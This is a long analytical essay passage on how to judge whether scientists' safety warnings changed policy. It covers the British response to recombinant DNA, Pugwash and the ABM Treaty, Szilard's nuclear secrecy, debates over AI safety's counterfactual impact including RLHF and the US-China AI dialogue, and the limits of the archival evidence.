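The biologists' letter appeared in *Nature* on 19 July 1974. The political scientist Alan Russell (1984) describes the British response in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*. On 26 July a British advisory board on research announced a working party under Lord Ashby to assess the technique's benefits and hazards. The Medical Research Council had started to consider its response before the letter came out. In July it wrote confidentially to its laboratory directors, in effect banning the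 experiments that Berg's group had questioned.

Ashby's group reported in January 1975, the month before Asilomar. It recommended that the research continue under rigorous safeguards, with a biological safety officer in each laboratory and a central service to advise them. That August the government appointed a second group, under Sir Robert Williams, to write a code of practice. The education secretary later told Parliament that he had appointed it "in the light of the Ashby Report" (Hansard, *HC Deb 05 August 1976 vol 916 cc1013-4W*, 1976).

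Britain also had its own reason to worry about laboratories. In February 1973, a technician in London caught smallpox after watching a colleague harvest the virus. Her doctors first suspected meningitis and put her on a public ward, where two people visiting the patient in the next bed became infected and died. After an inquiry, the government set up a working party on dangerous germs in laboratories. British officials were therefore already discussing how germs escape when the biologists' letter arrived, and Russell thinks this is partly why they reacted so quickly.

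All this seems to be strong evidence that Asilomar made little difference there. Before the conference met, the country had recently had its own scare, and it already had a ban on the riskiest experiments and the outline of a regulatory system.

### How independent the British rules were

British officials did not start thinking about recombinant DNA on their own, so Britain is a poor test of what happens without a warning from scientists. *Tailored genes* (Dixon, 1975) described Ashby's study as one "triggered by high-level calls for a world-wide ban" on such experiments. Russell also credits discussions between Berg's group and other scientists in the months before the letter appeared.

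The British and American efforts then became harder to separate. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Sydney Brenner gave written evidence to Ashby's group, joined the organising committee for Asilomar, and kept Berg informed about the likely British conclusions. By November 1974 these were optimistic that suitable physical and biological containment could control the hazards. Three months later Brenner led the session on biological containment at Asilomar. Ashby's group had published its report in time for the conference to use it, and Russell concludes that the report influenced the conference, which in turn influenced British policy. Wright treats the American and British policies as variations on a single Asilomar legacy.

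The rest of western Europe is even less useful as a comparison. In February 1976 a committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading scientists, recommended that western European countries other than Britain adopt the forthcoming American guidelines. One member argued that this was the only possible course. Many members also sat on their own countries' committees, where they could lobby for adoption. Many countries ended up with similar rules, but most of them had copied from the same source.

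The Americans weren't working alone either. Two members of the EMBO committee followed the NIH's drafting meetings in 1975, and another warned the agency in early 1976 that the evidence did not justify stricter rules. The journalist Nicholas Wade thought EMBO had a kind of "veto power" over the guidelines. So a historian who asks what would have happened without Asilomar has to decide what these Europeans would have done instead.

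Britain still helps separate the letter's effect from the conference's, because the Medical Research Council's ban, Ashby's inquiry and his recommendations all came after the letter and before the conference. A warning from respected scientists was therefore enough to make British funders act. The NIH had received the same warning and had already set up the advisory committee that met the day after Asilomar, so it would probably have issued some rules even without the conference.

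Asilomar more plausibly influenced what the rules contained. Ashby's group never ranked types of recombinant DNA experiment by risk. It expected each laboratory's safety officer to advise on precautions and thought that good routine practice for handling germs would mostly be enough. Russell calls Asilomar "more cautious and specific", and Britain did not work out its own system in detail until the Williams report of 1976. Asilomar may have made the British rules more careful, or the British may have just needed more time, and by then they had the American guidelines to look at.

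### British rules without the biologists

It is harder to say what Britain would have done without any warning about recombinant DNA, but its response to smallpox offers a clue. The smallpox inquiry led to a Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, independently of Berg and Asilomar. This was a small panel of experts whose authority depended on the respect of people working in laboratories. Williams's group considered making the panel responsible for recombinant DNA too, but decided against it because the risks of the new experiments were much less certain than those of known germs.

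Britain instead created the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group. Its nineteen members were eight scientific and medical experts, four trade union representatives, four representatives of the public interest, two management representatives and an independent chairman. Laboratories sent the group their proposed experiments and it advised on precautions for each one, whereas an American scientist could look up the requirements in the NIH guidelines. By mid-February 1978 the group had received 102 proposals from 27 centres.

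From August 1978 British laboratories had a legal duty to notify the group, under a 1974 law on safety at work that Parliament had passed for other reasons. The duty applied to companies as well as universities, so Britain avoided the gap that had worried Senator Kennedy. (The first draft of the regulations defined genetic manipulation so broadly that critics thought it covered making yoghurt.)

The pathogens group worked less well than the other advisory group. In 1976 one of its inspectors visited a smallpox laboratory at Birmingham University. He overlooked several deficiencies, including the lack of an airlock and a shower, because he trusted the reputation of the scientist in charge. In 1978 smallpox killed a photographer who worked at the university. The pathogens group later gained trade union members, which made it more like the newer group.

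Without the biologists' warning, Britain would probably still have had a body concerned with laboratory safety and a law that could be applied to industry. Officials might eventually have extended both to recombinant DNA, but probably later and with a smaller, more deferential committee. This is a guess based on one country and one bad inspection, but it suggests that the scientists brought regulation forward and improved it, even if some regulation was coming anyway.

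The British case also complicates the argument that Asilomar led naturally to self-regulation. Shirley Williams, the education secretary who set up the British group, knew that appointing too many scientists from the field would effectively let them regulate themselves. The trade union that lobbied for seats had become interested partly through a biochemist with American contacts. The same scientific alarm led to a committee dominated by scientists in the United States and one where they were a minority in Britain.

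### Putting a number on the missile treaty

The ABM Treaty has no comparison case like Britain, so any estimate of what would have happened without Pugwash has to rest on judgment. Putting numbers on that judgment can at least show where people disagree.

One analyst who worked through Evangelista's evidence thought Soviet leaders were about as likely to have already lost faith in missile defence as to still have hopes for it. This gives a probability of 0.5 that they were not already set on limits.

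The scientists could have made the difference only if that was so, if their argument reached the leaders, and if nobody else would have persuaded them. Suppose the chance that the argument reached them was 0.8, and the chance that nobody else would have persuaded them was 0.5. These two figures are illustrative, and no historian has proposed them. Multiplying the three gives:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20

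On these assumptions, the scientists raised the chance of a treaty by 20 percentage points. In 50 of 100 imagined versions of the Cold War, the leaders accept limits whatever the scientists do. In 40 of the other 50, the scientists convince them. But in 20 of those 40, somebody else, such as an American negotiator, would have convinced them anyway. That leaves 20 versions in which there is a treaty only because of the scientists.

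The last two figures could reasonably be much higher or lower, because so little is known about what advice Soviet leaders received. The table shows how the answer changes if a sceptic lowers them or a supporter raises them. Its figures are all illustrative except the 0.5 in the first column of figures.

| View | Leaders not already set on limits | Argument reached them | Nobody else would have persuaded them | Chance of a treaty without the scientists | Chance with them | Rise |
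|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 75% | 95% | 20 points |
| Favourable | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 55% | about 95% | about 40 points |

In every row, the chance of a treaty is about 95% with the scientists involved. Anyone who held one of these views would have expected the treaty, so knowing that Nixon and Brezhnev signed it doesn't help us choose between the views. They differ only on how likely a treaty was without the scientists, with estimates from 55% to 90%.

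If the first figure is right, and there was an even chance that the leaders had already made up their minds, the scientists can't have raised the probability of the treaty by more than 50 percentage points, however persuasive they were. Anyone who believes that the treaty would have been impossible without Pugwash has to reject those even odds, which would take new evidence about what Soviet leaders thought of their own technology.

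The analyst who proposed the even odds was otherwise closer to the favourable view, and thought ordinary bargaining was quite unlikely to have produced the same limits if the leaders still had hopes for missile defence. One reader of the analysis was puzzled by its conclusion that unofficial talks can have "very large effects", since the leaders seemed more likely than not to agree anyway, and asked for probabilities instead. Both positions seem reasonable given the table, because a rise of 40 percentage points is a very large effect for a few dozen scientists, even if the treaty was more likely than not without them.

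The calculation assumes that the argument convinced the leaders whenever it reached them, which makes the scientists' contribution look larger. It also ignores timing. If a treaty would otherwise have come in 1975, the scientists get full credit or none, depending on the cutoff date chosen. The third figure depends on what we imagine removing from history. If we remove Pugwash but other scientists still travel to Moscow, somebody else is more likely to persuade the leaders, so the rise attributable to Pugwash is smaller.

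### What companies would have done anyway

In 2026, people who work on AI safety had a similar argument about their own record after Dylan Matthews published the essay *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026). Matthews had attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 as a Vox journalist and come away worried that speculation about AI would distract the movement from helping poor people and animals. He now works for Coefficient Giving and thinks he was badly wrong.

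Three of the people Matthews met there later did influential work. Chris Olah more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, and co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell shaped the personality of Anthropic's Claude models, and Buck Shlegeris founded the safety group Redwood Research. Matthews mainly argued that this community had been good at predicting the future. Some readers agreed but doubted that the community had changed the future much.

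The sceptic with the most detailed argument thought that AI would have developed in much the same way without the safety movement. AI companies have commercial reasons to study what goes on inside their models, because customers don't want a black box, and any company trying to sell a reliable product would test for bad behaviour. Films such as *The Terminator* had made people afraid of intelligent machines decades earlier. The sceptic also said that Good Ancestors, an Australian advocacy group, had probably contributed something to the government's plans for an AI safety institute. But the government's statements mostly emphasised fake pornography and jobs, so it might have acted without the group.

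Defenders replied that the movement had produced more and better-staffed government institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, and programmes that train people to work on safety. Much of this relied on people willing to take less pay or less glamorous jobs. Defenders conceded that some of it would have happened anyway, but argued that getting it earlier was still worth something.

The sceptic's commercial explanation fits recent interpretability research better than its beginnings. When Olah started, no company had millions of chatbot customers who might complain about a black box. Companies also seem more likely to pay to make products reliable than to look for dangers that no customer has yet encountered. For the Australian institute, the sceptic checked, as a historian would, whether the government's stated reasons matched those of the people claiming credit. Internal advice to ministers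 would be better evidence, since governments don't always announce all their reasons.

One participant compared companies with a rough search of recent interpretability papers, which suggested that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were ahead of OpenAI in citations, and that OpenAI was far ahead of everyone else. All these companies want to sell reliable products. If that were the only reason they did interpretability research, they should be doing more similar amounts of it, so the differences suggest that it matters who works there.

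This comparison has the same weakness as the British one. Researchers read one another's papers and move between companies, so no company shows what the industry would have done without a safety movement. The companies also differ in how much research they can afford and how much they publish. A reputation for safety can itself attract customers, which makes it hard to separate commercial motives from concern about safety.

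The value of an earlier start depends partly on how soon dangerous AI arrives. Having independent evaluators start work two years earlier could matter enormously if the danger is three years away, but hardly at all if it is forty years away. The defenders can reasonably claim credit for timing, as Manifund did with Timaeus, but neither side said when the institutes and evaluators would otherwise have appeared.

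In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, another reply to Matthews, henryaj argues that people worried about AI helped to build it faster. Two early effective altruists, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments to train a language model to be a helpful assistant. Others in the movement worked out early how predictably models improve with scale, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway.

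Whether the same outcome would have come anyway has to be asked of both the harm and the good. Someone who excuses the safety researchers because companies would soon have invented training from human feedback should ask whether companies would also have invented interpretability. A sceptic who thinks the movement made no difference can't easily blame it for speeding up AI. The answers may differ, because human feedback made chatbots much easier to sell, which gave companies a strong reason to develop it, while interpretability offered a less certain reward. On commercial incentives alone, training from human feedback looks more likely to have come anyway. That doesn't settle how much sooner it came because of safety work, and a few years' acceleration could be the most important effect, whether harmful or good.

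### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest current equivalent to the early Pugwash conferences may be the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, scientists from China, the West and elsewhere met in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. They issued a statement each time. The Shanghai participants included Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, two of the world's most eminent computer scientists.

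In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and their governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a communication channel for serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue had begun. Evangelista's four steps for the missile treaty, slightly adapted, can help check whether the scientists' meetings contributed to this outcome.

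There is good evidence for the first step, that scientists from rival countries reached a common position, because they published it. In the Venice statement, which appeared in Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they asked governments to make AI developers demonstrate that their systems would not cross red lines, the limits on AI behaviour that the Beijing meeting had proposed. They also wanted plans for reporting and handling incidents, and an international body that could eventually set standards.

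The IDAIS statements don't show that the meetings changed anyone's mind. The scientists may have accepted the invitation because they already agreed. The evidence for Pugwash is better because two Americans saw Millionshchikov before and after he heard their argument. Someone would need to find a participant who arrived at IDAIS as a sceptic to establish the same there.

The next step is from the scientists to officials. There is so far no public evidence that a participant put the case to anyone who worked on the September agreement, though some may well have done so privately. Two months is very little time for such a conversation to become public, and historians of Pugwash still lack evidence of many such conversations after fifty years.

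There is a little evidence that the governments took up the scientists' ideas, because the Venice statement called for incident reporting and the governments then agreed on a channel for incidents. But this match is much weaker than the one between the 1962 Pugwash proposal for sealed monitoring stations and the Soviet offer four months later, because a hotline is an obvious idea and the scientists had asked for a good deal more. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone" and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it.

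The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue in almost identical terms, except that the White House used Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". Both governments promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither description mentions red lines or an international body, either of which would have been a more distinctive sign of the scientists' influence.

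There is no evidence yet that the governments needed the scientists to reach this agreement. Other explanations are better documented. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two governments had already agreed at a summit in May to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That would be a reason for Washington to want the talks even if no scientist recommended them.

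Officials also did much of the visible work. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the two sides discussed AI during economic and trade consultations a few days before the summit. Berkowitz reports that Bessent concentrated on the incident channel in his meetings with Chinese officials that weekend. AI was already a major subject for world leaders that month and had come up at the United Nations before Xi arrived in Washington (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #82*, 2026).

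Even if unofficial talks did help, IDAIS would have to share the credit. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026), published a week before the summit, described an informal network of dialogues at think tanks and universities. Brookings' *From Geneva* features R. David Edelman, who had spent seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security that began well before the first IDAIS meeting. An evaluator estimating what would have happened without IDAIS would have to assume that these other dialogues still took place.

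For now, the case that IDAIS influenced the agreement is much weaker than the case that Pugwash influenced the ABM Treaty. That could change if an official who worked on the agreement testified to the influence, or if the two governments eventually adopted red lines that closely resemble the ones the scientists wrote in Beijing.

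## What should count as success

Historians who agree that scientists changed a policy can still disagree about whether the scientists succeeded, because the new policy may have greatly reduced the danger, barely reduced it, or even increased it. Similarly, villagers can successfully petition for a traffic light that prevents no injuries because drivers there were already careful.

### What the missile treaty was worth

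The analyst who gave even odds that Soviet leaders had already lost faith in missile defence also thinks the ABM Treaty did little directly to slow the arms race. The Soviet warhead stockpile grew quickly after 1972 with the treaty in force, and the analyst doubts it would have grown much faster without it. The treaty probably didn't prevent many interceptors from being built either. Soviet missile defence projects had been failing, and the United States had no plans for a system that could stop a full-scale Soviet attack.

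The analyst still considers the treaty very useful because it improved relations. In 1972 the two countries agreed for the first time to limit their nuclear forces, and many writers think this made later talks easier. Both governments had publicly accepted that missile defences could be destabilising and that their arsenals should be roughly equal. The analyst thinks this reassured each side even if Soviet officials were only using American language to get a deal. That seems too generous, because the Americans would then have been reassured about something that wasn't true.

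Supporters of the treaty make the larger claim that it prevented a costly competition between interceptors and warheads. They can point to the warheads that the United States added in response to the interceptors around Moscow. The growth of the Soviet stockpile doesn't count against this claim, because the United States would have been the one to add warheads in response to more Soviet interceptors. The American stockpile grew for a while after 1972 and then shrank slightly, but it might have kept growing if the Soviet Union had begun to defend other cities.

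Whether the Soviet Union would have done so depends on what its leaders thought of the technology. The scientists' influence depends on the same thing, so it is a mistake to estimate the treaty's value and the scientists' influence separately and multiply them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leaders were equally likely to still have hopes for missile defence or to have given up, and that the treaty prevented 1,000 warheads in the first case and none in the second. The scientists could only have made the difference if the leaders still had hopes, so if they raised the overall chance of a treaty by 20 percentage points, their share is 20% of 1,000, or 200 warheads. Multiplying 20% by the treaty's average effect of 500 warheads would give only 100. The simple calculation understates the scientists' contribution whenever the treaty did more good in the cases where they were needed.

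The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. For people who want to abolish nuclear weapons, thirty years of limits on interceptors was never much of a success. Zia Mian, a physicist at Princeton University, argued in 2019 that the recent turn away from restraint had exposed contradictions in arms control as a way to end the threat of nuclear war. The withdrawal is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that the treaty made the Cold War safer, because the Cold War was over by then.

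The analyst also argues that, given what the scientists knew in 1964, it made sense to oppose missile defences, even if the technology later proved disappointing. Both superpowers were developing such systems, and one of them might well have built a system that worked, or one that looked good enough to frighten the other.

### How the hazards of recombinant DNA shrank

Recombinant DNA also turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared. To start an epidemic, modified bacteria would have had to escape from a laboratory, settle in somebody's gut, compete with the bacteria already there, and make the person ill. By about 1978 biologists had evidence against most of these steps. Almost all experts on infectious disease agreed that K12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, could not colonise a healthy human gut, and that a bit of foreign DNA would not make it dangerous.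 In survival tests, ordinary bacteria outcompeted modified ones. There were also signs that bacteria sometimes pick up foreign DNA in nature, so the new combinations were less novel than they had seemed.

By then, more than 250 studies had produced no sign of harm. Some signatories of the 1974 letter drafted a statement calling their earlier fears exaggerated. The statement also opposed a federal law on the research, so they had a reason to make the evidence sound conclusive. But they were right that the fears were exaggerated. By 1995, researchers had done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and Berg and Singer accepted that the scientists who had relied on "intuition and expertise" in seeing no risk at all had been correct.

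James Watson had signed the letter too, and came to regret it. Distillations, a history of science magazine, quotes him calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of". In 1978 he published an article called *Trying to bury Asilomar*. The quotation site Quotewise attributes to him the rule that scientists should never postpone experiments with clear benefits for fear of dangers that nobody can quantify.

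Fredrickson, who ran the system, makes a better criticism in his memoir. He writes that the restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Biologists needed to do the experiments to find out whether they were safe, so strict rules also delayed the evidence for relaxing those rules.

### Judging a precaution by what people knew

The usual reply to Watson is that nobody in 1974 knew the dangers would be so small. Berg told Discover that his group had concluded "we didn't really know if there is any danger", and that asking colleagues to wait was the only honest response. The ethicist LeRoy Walters makes the same defence of the precautions in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. Scientists already knew that infectious microbes and tumour viruses could harm laboratory workers, but had no firm basis for estimating what the new combinations would do. Walters thinks the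 precautions set research back by two or three years at most. He served three terms on the NIH's advisory committee, so he isn't a neutral judge of its work.

A precaution can be sensible even if the danger never existed. Suppose a biologist in 1974 thought there was a 1% chance that careless experiments would start an epidemic and kill 10,000 people. That is 100 deaths on average, so precautions that halved the risk would save 50 lives. If the precautions also delayed new medicines by two years, and each year of delay led to 20 deaths, they would still be narrowly worth taking, because 50 is more than 40. If the chance of an epidemic was 0.5%, the precautions would save only 25 lives on average, fewer than the 40 lost to the delay, so they would be a mistake.

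Berg's group had no way to choose between 1% and 0.5%. Watson's rule avoids this problem by having scientists ignore a danger until somebody can measure it, but it would give them the most freedom with the techniques they understood least.

What people knew also changed quickly, so a defence of the moratorium doesn't automatically justify everything that followed. A seven-month pause in 1974 was much easier to defend than strict rules in 1978, when most of the reassuring evidence was available. Walters concedes that the NIH's first guidelines had no clear process for revision, and that this caused more trouble than their initial strictness. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, one of the first to urge caution, worried that the agency was relaxing the rules too slowly. In 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's organisers supported making the rules voluntary.

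Whether to judge by results or by what people knew at the time depends on the purpose. How many people Asilomar saved from recombinant DNA is a question about results, and the answer is probably none. To decide whether the biologists had good judgment, we should ask what they could reasonably have believed in 1974. By that standard, their judgment was fairly good, unless specialists in infectious disease could have told them then what almost all of those specialists agreed on a few years later.

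### Leo Szilard and the atomic bomb

Time's *Doomsday* compared the 1974 moratorium to physicists' 1939 attempt to keep atomic research out of German hands. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York who later took part in Pugwash, was behind that attempt. It is hard to say whether he made the world safer, because he tried to keep nuclear research secret and also urged the American government to support it.

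In early 1939 physicists had just learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released more neutrons, these could split other atoms in a chain reaction, and somebody might be able to build a bomb. Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. The historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how he nearly succeeded. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but then agreed to delay the Columbia group's results. Prominent British physicists and a laboratory in Washington promised to help.

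Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the pact. They doubted everyone would keep to it, since it seemed to come from two refugees, and a mistaken news report made them think Americans had already published the main result. On 22 April the journal *Nature* printed their estimate that each split released three or four neutrons. Weart thinks this set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

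Szilard did better in 1940. Fermi and a student had discovered that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down and keep a chain reaction going. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish this. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague persuaded him to agree. German scientists made their own measurements, wrongly concluded that carbon would not work, and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they could never get enough of. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist who knew Szilard, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject.

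Whether this second campaign succeeded depends on the measure. It achieved almost complete adoption, because the editors and leading physicists went along with it, but it didn't change government policy. Szilard had asked a government committee for help that April, and an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, but the government itself did nothing.

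If success means less danger, the answer is somewhere in between. Katja Grace studied Szilard as well as Asilomar, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions. She thought his efforts had probably slowed the German project on average, but might not have made much difference, because the German project was far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. The secrecy may also have slowed Germany's enemies, since British scientists continued to think carbon was unpromising. The policy score is the most misleading of the three here, because the scientists could keep the carbon result from Germany without the government's help.

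Szilard's other effort was a letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939, which he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign. It warned that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the usual account, in which the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. If that account is right, Szilard helped to create the weapons that the United States dropped on Japan and that the superpowers stockpiled over the next four decades. Germany never came close to building a bomb. The letter was a reasonable precaution given what he knew, but its results could make it one of the most harmful things a scientist concerned about safety has ever done.

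Historians doubt the letter had so much influence. Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee on uranium, but Grace found no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration of the American programme. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014) that by early 1941 the committee had concluded that nobody was likely to build an atomic bomb soon. The push came from Britain, where a similar committee had decided that a bomb would be much easier to make than the American committee thought. The British committee sent a physicist to tell the Americans, who took the work away from the uranium committee and sped it up. Wellerstein thinks the American government encouraged people to exaggerate the letter's importance after the war, because Einstein was a famous pacifist and his support made the bomb look justified.

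If Wellerstein is right, Szilard's failure in Paris may have mattered more to the American bomb than his letter did. The French paper helped start the British research, which revived the American programme. If Joliot had agreed to wait, both might have started later.

### Training AI on human feedback

Paul Christiano had a similar dispute with his critics over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training AI on people's judgments that he helped develop at OpenAI. He meant it as a first step towards safe AI. By 2023 it had become a key part of training leading language models, including GPT-4 and Claude, and some people concerned about safety thought he had mainly helped AI companies make a better product.

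In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends the work by arguing that researchers can't properly study how a basic method fails until somebody has built it. More ambitious safety proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also rely on the basic method. But he admits he expected some of these ideas to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. His opponents could therefore say that researchers should have waited, which he considers the most compelling argument that the work had little impact.

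Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, 0.3% would be about four days. He calls this a large acceleration in some sense, but not a major harm.

One critic thought the harm was much greater, arguing that RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft equivalent to an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought training the model on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF.

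Christiano and the critic agreed on more once they compared figures. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was happy to accept. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT could have let OpenAI delay powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen. Both estimates are far more than four days, but RLHF accounts for only part of ChatGPT's success, and Christiano was responsible for only part of RLHF.

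Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon provided some evidence for the critic. It behaved so badly that the critic considered it commercially unviable, and Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF. This suggested that companies had no good substitute for RLHF. But the claim about its training was a guess, and another reader thought that Microsoft had simply done a poor job.

Another critic argued that RLHF could not have done any good on balance, because either companies would have developed it anyway and Christiano's work made no difference, or they wouldn't have and his work sped up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if somebody else would eventually do it, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

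Christiano is right about this, and the timing may help his case. His team developed RLHF before it had much commercial value, so safety researchers could study it for several years while it did little to speed up the industry. The first critic's best reply is that even a year and a half after GPT-3, the only companies with their own versions of RLHF were OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. If so, safety researchers also brought its commercial uses forward. Christiano estimates the harm in days but doesn't estimate the benefit, so his figures can't show which was larger.

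### Signatures and citations

Funders can't wait for arguments like this to end, so they often use a proxy outcome, a measurable stand-in for the result they care about. One common proxy is the number of signatures on a petition. In July 1945 Szilard circulated a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. According to the Nuclear Museum, many scientists at Oak Ridge, one of the Manhattan Project's main sites, were willing to sign before the military stopped the petition. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, thought it was a good idea but felt that the military had long since decided to use the bomb "no matter what". The number of signatures was evidence of what scientists thought, but not of what the government would do.

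Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, whose report *Linkpost* reviews, conclude from such failures that to influence decisions reliably, "you must yourself be the decision-maker". The censorship of 1940 fits this, because scientists ran the journals. The politicians whose signatures ControlAI collects have some power over the decision, since each has a vote but none can pass a law alone. Their signatures are therefore better evidence of future policy than the scientists' were, though signing a statement is much easier for a politician than voting for a law that companies oppose.

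Official documents are another common proxy for success. When somebody asked for examples of work that had reduced existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse), the answers included a section of the British government's AI strategy and a 2021 report by the UN secretary-general. The questioner found it hard to tell whether such achievements had reduced the risk at all.

Citthe number of citations or users as a measure of success, and a further problem appears, because both can rise with the harm as well as the benefit. By either measure, RLHF is one of the most successful ideas ever to come out of AI safety research. That would be true whether its wide use made many models easier to control, as Christiano argues, or sped up the race, as his critics argue.

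## What evidence each verdict rests on

Most of the case that Pugwash influenced Soviet policy comes from one book, Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*. In 2020, when the book was twenty years old, Kraft and Sachse noted that it was still the only book-length study of Pugwash to examine a single country in depth. The analyst who gave even odds on what Soviet leaders thought of missile defence relied heavily on the book, and admitted examining certain routes of influence partly because Evangelista had already documented them. Karnofsky had not reviewed a highly detailed case for Pugwash's impact and was reading a summary of the same small literature. Because these verdicts draw on the same sources, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

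Scores for AI safety work come from many more people, but many of them know each other, and they often have to rely on the projects' own accounts.

### Why historians have so little to work with

A historian tracing one argument from an American physicist to the Soviet leadership would have to work in several countries and languages. Rotblat's papers are in Cambridge, England, Millionshchikov's are in Moscow, and those of the West German scientists' association that took part are in Koblenz. Archives mostly keep Pugwash material by country, which is one reason Kraft and Sachse organised their book that way. A conversation between an American and a Russian may therefore survive as two separate accounts thousands of miles apart, or may not survive at all.

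Many conversations left no record, partly because Pugwash's leaders knew spies could exploit the meetings. The published statements are a poor guide to who persuaded whom, because a text everyone could accept leaves out most of the disagreement.

Many government files are still closed, and the open ones are biased because diplomats write memos about their own work. A historian who relies on official papers will tend to credit officials, just as one who relies on Rotblat's papers will tend to credit scientists.

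The special issue of the *Journal of Cold War Studies* that Kraft and colleagues edited in 2018 largely left impact aside. Its articles cover Austria, Britain, China, Czechoslovakia, Japan and West Germany, but not the United States or the Soviet Union, the two countries that signed the ABM Treaty. In the review forum by Evangelista and colleagues, Clavarino called impact probably the hardest question to assess and thought the contributors had "perhaps wisely" not fully addressed it. She may be right, since a guess based on other countries' archives would have been worth little. But the contributors' silence should not be counted as a finding that Pugwash had no impact.

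Kraft and Sachse chose to study what Pugwash meant to the people involved rather than its influence in the narrow sense. Historians can do that, but a donor deciding whether to pay for similar meetings still needs to know whether they change what governments do.

The evidence may improve. Evangelista wrote in the forum that David Holloway, Fabian Lüscher, Geoffrey Roberts and several Russian scholars have given a much richer account of the Soviet side in newer work than he could in 1999.

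### What participants remember and report

Participants wrote most of the early histories of Pugwash. Rotblat wrote several, and in Italy most of the publications are by Francesco Calogero, Pugwash's secretary general from 1989 to 1997. These authors knew things no outsider could have found out, but they chose what to include. According to Kraft and Sachse, such accounts highlight what the participants saw as successes.

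Participants also decided what to keep. As evidence of Pugwash's importance, Kraft and Sachse cite praise from Helmut Schmidt of West Germany, in a 1984 letter held in Rotblat's papers, and from Gorbachev, in a documentary about Rotblat. In 2024 a former member of Pugwash's staff gave Christiansen and Simonen another version of Gorbachev's praise. Politicians who thought the conferences were a waste of time had no reason to write to Rotblat, so his papers are unlikely to record their views.

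Pugwash's supporters credit it with contributing to different sets of treaties. ISYP's *What is Pugwash?*, a page by the organisation's student and youth body, calls the conferences "formative" in the development of five. Christiansen and Simonen list seven agreements, and Millionshchikov listed six in his 1972 report. All three lists include the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. This overlap is weak corroboration, because all the authors belonged to Pugwash and the later ones may have repeated what members had been telling each other for decades. The seabed treaty appears only in Millionshchikov's list, perhaps because few people now remember it.

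Millionshchikov's report also shows why readers can't correct for a witness's bias just by believing a little less of everything. He wrote it to keep the Soviet state's support, which gave him a reason to exaggerate. But if American physicists had talked him out of his faith in missile defence, he could hardly have told his superiors, because it would have sounded as though foreigners had turned him against a Soviet weapon. He may therefore have overstated Pugwash's influence on governments and left out the best evidence for it.

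The physicist Andrei Sakharov judged the Soviet delegates much more harshly. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a conference paper from July 2026, examines the letters he wrote to the organisation in 1975 and 1982, and reports that in the second he called the delegates "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine". Sakharov knew Soviet science from the inside, but the state that sent these delegates was persecuting him, so he had reason to think the worst of them. His charge is also stronger evidence that they didn't speak freely than that they learned nothing, because a disciplined functionary can still report an argument to his superiors, who may be readier to trust him.

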